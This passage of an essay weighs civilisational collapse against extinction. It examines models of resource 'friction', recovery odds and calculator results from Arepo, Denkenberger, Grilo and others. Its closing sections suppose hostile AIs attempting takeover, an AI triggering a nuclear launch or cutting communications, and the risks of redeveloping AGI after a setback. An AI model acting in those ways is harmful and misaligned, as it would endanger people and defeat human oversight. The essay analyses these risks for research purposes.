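| Ours | 40 | 96% | 89% | 52% |
| Second, no friction (f = 1) | 120 | 89% | 70% | 14% |
| Second, f = 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 60% | 6% |
| Second, f = 4 | 480 | 62% | 24% | 0.04% |
| Second, f = 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 0.3% | about 0 |

The row without friction isn't in Arepo's essay but follows from his formula. (He also gives 87% for our own chance at a risk of 0.3%, where the formula gives 89%.) It shows that used-up resources account for only part of the decline. At the lowest risk, a collapse followed by a rebuilding with friction of 1.4 reduces the chance from 96% to 84%. Seven of those twelve points come from having to live through the first 80 years again. To match our present 96%, a second civilisation would have to get through its time of perils three times as fast as we would. At friction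 of 4 or 16, though, the slowdown causes most of the decline.

Two of Arepo's captions make mild friction look worse than it is. He says the results for a fourfold slowdown also apply to the fourth civilisation if friction is 1.4 each time, and those for a sixteenfold slowdown to the fifth. His 1.4 is the square root of 2, so the slowdown reaches 4 after four rebuildings and 16 after eight. The captions should name the fifth and ninth civilisations. In the example above, the fifth civilisation would have a 62% chance of success rather than 15%.

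Arepo admits that the inputs are mostly rough guesses. He got 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to develop a colony on Mars, and his longest estimate, 360 years, from a poll of five people in the EA movement. He got the two lower risks by adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He based the highest on his own reading of the nuclear near misses, including President Kennedy's view that the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even.

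Friction is the least certain of all. Arepo thinks it is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude, and says a reasonable value could be well above 16. He took rough inspiration from energy return on investment, the energy a source yields for each unit used to obtain it. A value of 1.4 might apply if renewables turned out better than expected or nuclear power could supply most of the energy. A value of 16 might apply if most energy had to come from solar power without any gains in efficiency, or if shortages of key minerals multiplied the friction already caused by energy being harder to obtain.

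But a fall in energy return needn't slow progress in proportion. A source that returns 40 units of energy for each unit used to obtain them leaves 97.5% for other uses, and one that returns 10 leaves 90%, so a fourfold fall in return reduces the available energy by less than 8%. The effect becomes severe only when returns are very low, as with a source that returns 2 units and leaves half. Arepo's descriptions of these worlds are plausible, but he doesn't derive the friction values from them.

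He also treats friction as constant only for simplicity, and this assumption matters a great deal after several collapses. Humanity can lose its easy coal only once. If that loss caused a fourfold slowdown and nothing else ran short, the third civilisation would face the same 480 years as the second and have the same 62% chance, rather than the 15% it would have under constant friction.

If friction keeps compounding, it makes other shortages worse, because slower progress means more years of heavy consumption. With friction of 2, the second civilisation would need 240 years to get through its time of perils and the third 480. If each civilisation stays in its time of perils for the full period and uses phosphorus at our rate, the supply would run out 20 years into the third civilisation's time of perils on Arepo's lower estimate and during the fourth's on his upper estimate, far short of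 14 civilisations.

Charlie Guthmann, a Forum commenter, suggested that the yearly risk might also depend on friction. A society with few non-renewable resources might have to become more sustainable to survive, and its values might make it safer. But it might be more dangerous if survivors could still launch old nuclear weapons while struggling to rebuild. Arepo replied that users could treat risk and friction as independent at first and adjust them for the decision at hand.

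### Scrap, books and blueprints

Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilisations might develop as easily as we did, or more easily, because we would leave so much useful material on the ground. Rodriguez gives some good examples. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors could use a salvaged one to make many more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators and other basic parts.

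She guesses that scarcer resources and leftover goods together would make progress between 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast as before. If the same range applied to the time of perils, friction would be between 2 and about 0.67. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a base of 120 years, the second civilisation's chance of surviving that period would be 79% to 92%. She meant the range for the return to industry, so the conversion is loose, but it suggests that she and Arepo disagree less about the first rebuilding than their general attitudes imply.

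Arepo agrees that the leftovers would help but thinks the effect would be small. He expects most of them to be lost if the gap between civilisations is longer than a few centuries, or if another civilisation has risen and fallen in between. Collecting scrap over hundreds of miles might also cost more than mining a single site, though he has seen no estimates. He also argues that a windfall can't outweigh a burden that grows exponentially.

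That last argument is right about a long series of collapses, provided that friction does compound, but it doesn't settle what would happen after the first. If scrap and books doubled the pace of progress, they would offset friction of 2 for the second civilisation. The length of the gap before industry returns matters more. Rodriguez's best guess is 100 to 3,700 years. Most of our steel would still be usable after 100 years, but much of it might not be after 3,700. Dickens thinks that depletion probably outweighs the leftovers but isn't confident, and doubts that anyone understands the question well.

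Ord was more optimistic than Arepo in a 2024 Forum discussion. Arepo had complained that *The Precipice* treats nuclear war and similar disasters almost entirely as possible causes of immediate extinction. Ord replied that for many such risks he had assumed collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. On those numbers, permanent collapse and direct extinction contribute equally to his estimates. This weakens Arepo's inference that extinction must make up most of the existential risk Ord describes, which Arepo repeated in 2025.

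Arepo then suggested that scarce resources might keep later civilisations in the time of perils for much longer. Ord said his book discusses something similar, though mainly whether depletion would make it harder for civilisation to re-emerge, and that he still thought a second rise would be "easier and faster". Arepo gave three reasons for doubt. First, old blueprints would help people only up to the level the previous civilisation reached, and people would need to go much further. Second, many designs depend on the materials available at the time, so computers might have to be very different in a world without cheap plastics. Third, resource losses multiply from one civilisation to the next, while the lessons from earlier civilisations are at best additive.

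The first reason is strong, but it also counts against using a single friction value for the whole time of perils. Blueprints could help with the 80 years of technology that we have already developed, even if they were useless for the last 40. Suppose that a second civilisation covered the first part in half the time and the second in four times the time. It would need 40 + 160 = 200 years, and at a yearly risk of 0.1% its chance of getting through would be 82%. With a friction of 4 throughout, that chance would be 62%.

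Recovered knowledge might even speed up the later part of rebuilding. Matt Putz, another Forum commenter, thought that if the previous civilisation had reached something like AGI and historians recovered enough information, the economy might grow substantially faster than ours does today.

In an earlier comment on Arepo's 2022 models, Guthmann asked why resources had to decline at all, since people can invent renewable sources of energy and could leave durable equipment around the world for their successors. Arepo replied that windmills, solar panels and nuclear reactors need constant maintenance, and that most would probably stop working at a useful level within a couple of generations, so survivors would need to know how to rebuild them. Our abandoned machines would give them something to copy, but sturdier ones would take a lot of extra engineering and need protection from people who might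 wreck them before understanding their value. Guthmann later wondered whether manufacturers had ever had much reason to design energy equipment for long life instead of efficiency, and thought there might be easy ways to make it last longer. Neither of them had figures for how long such equipment could last or what it would cost.

### Does the apple tree illustrate the right problem?

Dickens objected that the parable is mainly about recovery, since people who have rebuilt the tall ladders can reach the high apples as before. Arepo conceded this and said he would try to fix it if he wrote a second version.

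Much of the evidence on resources concerns easy coal and scrap iron, which matter most to a society that is trying to industrialise. Arepo counts recovery as complete once a society reaches roughly the technology of 1945, so this evidence is less relevant to friction in the time of perils. That friction depends more on what a society needs later, such as uranium, phosphate for a large population and materials for advanced electronics. Arepo names depletion of uranium as a possible source of friction but doesn't estimate how much would be left. In his reply to Dickens, he also mentioned that progress might slow mainly when a society ran out of written knowledge from earlier civilisations. A second civilisation could then slow down even with plenty of resources.

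## How bad is a collapse compared with extinction, and does AI change the answer?

The friction formula gives a rough answer for one further attempt. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a collapse would be about 12%, 36% or 85% as bad as extinction, for friction of 1.4, 4 or 16 respectively. Arepo is referring to the last of these when he writes that a single collapse could be almost as bad as extinction. But these figures assume that the survivors recover, and they leave out any third or fourth attempt. The full calculator from 2024 includes both the chance of failed recovery and the later attempts.

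### Results from the full calculator

Arepo ran the calculator with one pessimistic and one optimistic set of inputs, and Denkenberger supplied his own set when he reviewed the work.

| | Arepo, pessimistic | Arepo, optimistic | Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of flourishing today | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Chance after a fall to preindustrial technology | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Relative cost of that fall | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
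| Chance after a fall to early industrial technology | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Relative cost of that fall | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

(Arepo calculated the relative losses from unrounded chances, so they differ slightly from what the rounded chances give.) The pessimistic case is closer to his best guess. It describes a fragile world where, for example, depleted resources mean that a single large shock could ruin the economy. The optimistic case is closer to what he thinks most longtermists believe, which is that rebuilding would be fairly easy, at least the first time.

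On the pessimistic inputs, a longtermist should prefer preventing a collapse if she can remove more than 2.3 percentage points of collapse risk for every point of extinction risk she could remove instead. On the optimistic inputs, the threshold is about six points. The pessimistic case gives little support to Parfit's claim that the last 1% of deaths matters far more than the first 99%, because the collapse accounts for 44% of the total loss and the step from collapse to extinction for the other 56%.

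Denkenberger is the least confident about the early part of rebuilding. From a preindustrial state, the calculator allows only extinction or a return to industry, so dividing the table's second row by its fourth gives the implied chance of regaining industry. This is roughly 88% and 86% for Arepo's two cases and 79% for Denkenberger. His relative cost is still lower than Arepo's best guess because he thinks a society that has regained industry would have prospects nearly as good as ours. The risk of never regaining industry makes up two-thirds of the cost on his inputs, but only a fifth in Arepo's pessimistic case.

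Arepo also used the calculator on smaller events, in what he calls very naive estimates. A war between great powers without nuclear weapons would be 1% to 2% as bad as extinction on his pessimistic inputs, and about a tenth of that on his optimistic ones. Denkenberger's inputs give 0.2% if the war mainly delays progress and 1.2% if it mainly speeds up harmful technologies. Settling a second planet would be worth half as much as averting extinction in the pessimistic case and 3% as much in the optimistic one.

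None of this includes damage to a surviving civilisation's values. Denkenberger's estimates of the total loss of future value can be much larger. According to Vasco Grilo, a Forum writer who estimates the risks of catastrophes, Denkenberger's 2022 analysis implies a 12% loss of future value from a 10% shortfall in world agriculture. Denkenberger has said that similar estimates can include changes that would not count as existential catastrophes, such as slightly worse values becoming fixed in an AI system.

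### Recovery or the later times of perils?

The simple calculator has fewer inputs, so it is easier to see what drives the result. Arepo's early estimate, which he asks readers not to take too seriously, gives a 52% chance of flourishing today, 28% from a future time of perils and 23% from a preindustrial state. The last two figures imply about an 82% chance of recovery. His inputs, an 85% chance of regaining industry and a 98% chance of going on from there, multiply to 83%. By this measure, a fall to preindustrial technology is 56% as bad as extinction.

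If the chance of recovery were 99%, higher than Arepo estimates, and his other results stayed the same, a collapse would still be about 47% as bad as extinction. Solving the whole chain again, so that the better odds also apply after later collapses, lowers this to about 44%. Arepo gives our time of perils a 51% chance of leading to other planets or the stars without a setback first, but gives later ones only 14%. If he is right about recovery but later times of perils would go as well as ours, a collapse would be about 17% as bad as extinction, which is just the chance that recovery fails. These calculations are not Arepo's, but they use his inputs.

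Arepo collected inputs from five other people too. They included Siao Si Looi, who illustrated his 2025 essay, and Sjir Hoeijmakers and two researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who gave theirs off the cuff. Solving the calculator's equations with each set of inputs gives these results:

| Inputs from | Chance today | Chance from a later time of perils | Odds of recovery | Relative cost of a preindustrial collapse |
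|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.02 |
| First Potsdam researcher | 66% | 66% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Hoeijmakers | 41% | 41% | 82% | 0.19 |
| Arepo | 52% | 28% | 83% | 0.56 |
| Looi | 17% | 17% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Second Potsdam researcher | 42% | 3% | 50% | 0.96 |

Comparing six people's guesses shows which ones matter to the result, but not what the true value is. Arepo, Hoeijmakers and the first Potsdam researcher almost agree about recovery, yet Arepo rates a collapse about three times as bad, relative to extinction, as the other two do, because he alone of the three expects later civilisations to do much worse than ours. Looi's estimate is nearly the same as Arepo's for a different reason. She gives later times of perils the same prospects as ours but thinks recovery is less likely than not.

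### Are such catastrophes likely enough to matter?

Grilo's main objection is that these catastrophes are very unlikely. He puts the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion, and the chance that its effects on the climate kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 3 in a million. He argues that if one such catastrophe is that unlikely, a series of them is hardly worth modelling, and donors might as well compare projects by the lives they save.

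Grilo doubts that human extinction would permanently end intelligent life on Earth. After an extinction like the one that ended the dinosaurs, he assumes an average wait of 132 million years for another intelligent species, and a billion years in which one could evolve. The chance that none appears is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. Arepo replied that Earth may stay habitable for intelligent life for only 100 to 500 million years, which raises the chance in Grilo's formula to between 2% and 47%. Arepo added that high intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident, and that a new species would find the uranium gone and the phosphate scattered over the seabed.

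Arepo said he was highly sceptical of point estimates for events we have almost no information about. Grilo answered that his upper estimates were not much higher than his averages. His arithmetic is right. If the average of a range of possible probabilities is one in ten billion, there cannot be a 10% chance that the true figure exceeds one in a billion. But this assumes that the average is right. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 must have an average of at least 1 in 10 million, some 17,000 times Grilo's figure for nuclear extinction. Grilo's position is supported by Arepo's complaint, in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, that putting numbers on forecasts biases people away from extreme probabilities, though many real probabilities are extreme. Arepo accepted that the calculators might not suit someone with Grilo's views.

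Dickens raised a milder version of this objection in 2025. He thought the essay had shown how to express a catastrophe as a fraction of an extinction, but not that the fractions were large or that the catastrophes were likely. He asked which assumptions would make other catastrophes a higher priority than AI. Arepo replied that he would also like to see this modelled, but that it would be extremely hard, partly because the answer depends on how AI would affect the other risks. Arepo's older models covered only three of the ten considerations he listed.

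He roughly calculated that a 1% to 2% yearly risk of a non-extinction catastrophe gives a 20% to 35% chance of one over 10 to 20 years. The low end should be nearer 10%, since 1% a year for ten years comes to 9.6%. If such a catastrophe cut the chance of flourishing by 10% or more, he thought it would be a bigger threat than AI under the more conservative estimates of AI risk, but a smaller one under the most pessimistic.

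The next table extends his calculation by multiplying the chance of a collapse over 20 years by three possible values for how bad a collapse would be relative to extinction. Each result is the chance of extinction that would be equally bad.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance over 20 years | Relative cost 0.10 | Relative cost 0.17 | Relative cost 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
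| 0.3% | 6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 33% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 14.6% |

Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% over a century, and someone who expects AGI soon would place most of that in the next 20 years. Only the bottom right-hand figure in the table exceeds 10%. Even with Arepo's pessimistic estimate of how bad a collapse is relative to extinction, collapse outweighs AI only if its yearly risk is above about 1.3%. Of the three risks in his essay, only the highest, 1.6%, is above that. With the published risk estimates, in the top two rows, collapse looks several times less important than AI. It could still deserve more money than it gets. Dickens himself pointed out that a cause with only a 10% chance of mattering can be the better use of the next dollar if almost nobody is spending on it.

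### MacAskill's second transition

In December 2025, MacAskill published a draft on the Forum that gives another reason why a collapse might do great harm even if recovery is nearly certain. Suppose that humanity builds superintelligent AI and survives. If a catastrophe then sets technology back at least 100 years, which he calls a catastrophic setback, humanity will eventually have to develop advanced AI again and could fail the second time.

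Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe on the first run, and q the chance of a catastrophic setback for a civilisation that survives it. If the second run is as dangerous as the first and no further setback occurs:

total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p

MacAskill uses Ord's total of about 17% for p and supposes that q is 10%. The second term is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4%, so the total rises to 18.4%. Allowing any number of setbacks raises it only to 18.5%, though that figure would be 29% if q were 50%.

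The model also implies how bad a setback is relative to extinction, though MacAskill doesn't put it that way. A civilisation that has survived the first run and suffers no setback is safe, so its chance of a good future is 1. After a setback, the chance is 1 − p. The setback is therefore p times as bad as extinction, or 0.17 times with Ord's figure, which happens to match the result of Arepo's optimistic case. If there is also a 5% chance that humanity never regains its technology, the figure rises to about 0.21.

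This mechanism doesn't require a shortage of resources, but the setback must come after AGI. An earlier collapse adds no second transition, because humanity hasn't yet faced the first. Arepo's depletion argument applies whenever the collapse happens. The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other, since MacAskill lists a depleted planet among the reasons a second transition might be riskier. He suspects it would be riskier anyway, because he thinks our society is on course to handle AI unusually well. If the first transition carries a 5% risk, a second carries a 20% risk, and the chance of a setback is 10%, the extra risk is about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk.

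Denkenberger asked whether MacAskill had drawn on Arepo's similar models, which Denkenberger remembered as covering a catastrophe before AGI. Arepo replied that his simple calculator would capture MacAskill's concern quite well if one replaced "multiplanetary" with "post-AGI". On Arepo's early estimate, falling from that state to a later time of perils would be about 0.65 times as bad as extinction, nearly four times MacAskill's figure of 0.17. But Arepo chose those inputs with planets in mind, and they reflect his general pessimism about later civilisations.

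Commenters pointed out that repeating the transition to AI may not repeat the full risk. If making AI safe is simply feasible or infeasible, and we just don't know which, then a civilisation that has managed it once will manage it again, and a setback adds no danger from that source. In mixed cases, a second run carries some risk, but less than the first. Suppose we think it equally likely that the transition carries no risk and that it carries a 34% risk. The risk of the first run is 17%, but surviving it is evidence that we live in the safer world, so the risk of a second run falls to about 13.5%.

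MacAskill agreed and added that engineered pandemics depend more on chance than AI does, so their relative importance should rise. He also argued that worlds where AI takeover is almost certain or almost impossible matter less to our decisions, because we can't change the outcome there. Arepo objected that if takeover is very unlikely, every other threat to flourishing becomes more important.

The second run also depends on how much knowledge survives. MacAskill expects most knowledge of how to make AI safe to disappear, because drives decay and the few experts would probably die. Some commenters thought that cheap digital copies would survive, or that anyone able to rebuild advanced AI would rediscover how to control it, since the techniques overlap. One noted that the worst case would be to remember how to build powerful systems but not how to make them safe.

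### When would AGI make the argument irrelevant?

Arepo says his 2025 essay is irrelevant if AGI will arrive within little more than a decade, will drive us extinct if it goes wrong, and will solve all our other problems if it goes well.

The first condition matters because the later AGI arrives, the more time there is for a collapse to come first. At Arepo's yearly risks of 0.1% to 1.6%, the chance of a collapse is between 0.3% and 5% over the next three years, and between 2% and 33% over 25 years. If AGI is only three years away, a collapse before it is a fairly small worry, but such an early date meets only the first of Arepo's conditions.

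The second condition could fail if AI wrecked civilisation without killing everyone. Arepo gives the examples of an AI system triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications. MacAskill adds a failed takeover, in which humans defeat a group of hostile AIs but the fighting destroys the electricity grid or escalates to nuclear war.

The third is the most doubtful. MacAskill thinks several rival powers may control superintelligent systems for decades, and that AI could make biological weapons cheaper even as it improves the detection of outbreaks. One commenter replied that a 10% chance of a setback after AGI seemed too high, because pandemics can't kill robots and a few AI systems could preserve expertise in almost every field. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect very rapid technological development even if developers stop adding computing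 power and their algorithms improve more slowly. In Arepo's formula, faster progress shortens the time of perils. If the remaining 40 years shrank to four, the yearly risk could rise about tenfold before our chances got worse. No one knows whether dangerous technologies would raise the yearly risk by more than that.

Someone who is 90% confident in each condition, and treats them as independent, should be 73% confident in all three. That leaves a 27% chance that Arepo's argument still applies, though a reader who accepts the argument should give it less weight than in a world without AI. One commenter thought that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify current spending on AI safety. Arepo replied that this depends on when AI might otherwise arrive, the yearly risk of other catastrophes and their long-term harm.

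Denkenberger thinks imminent AI changes what work should be done on other catastrophes more than it changes their importance. He thinks AI probably makes nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely. He would shift effort away from projects that take decades to produce results, such as major cuts to nuclear arsenals. He would focus instead on preventing a war that AI-enabled weapons systems or AI-related tensions might start, preparing to survive one, and giving early warning of pandemics.
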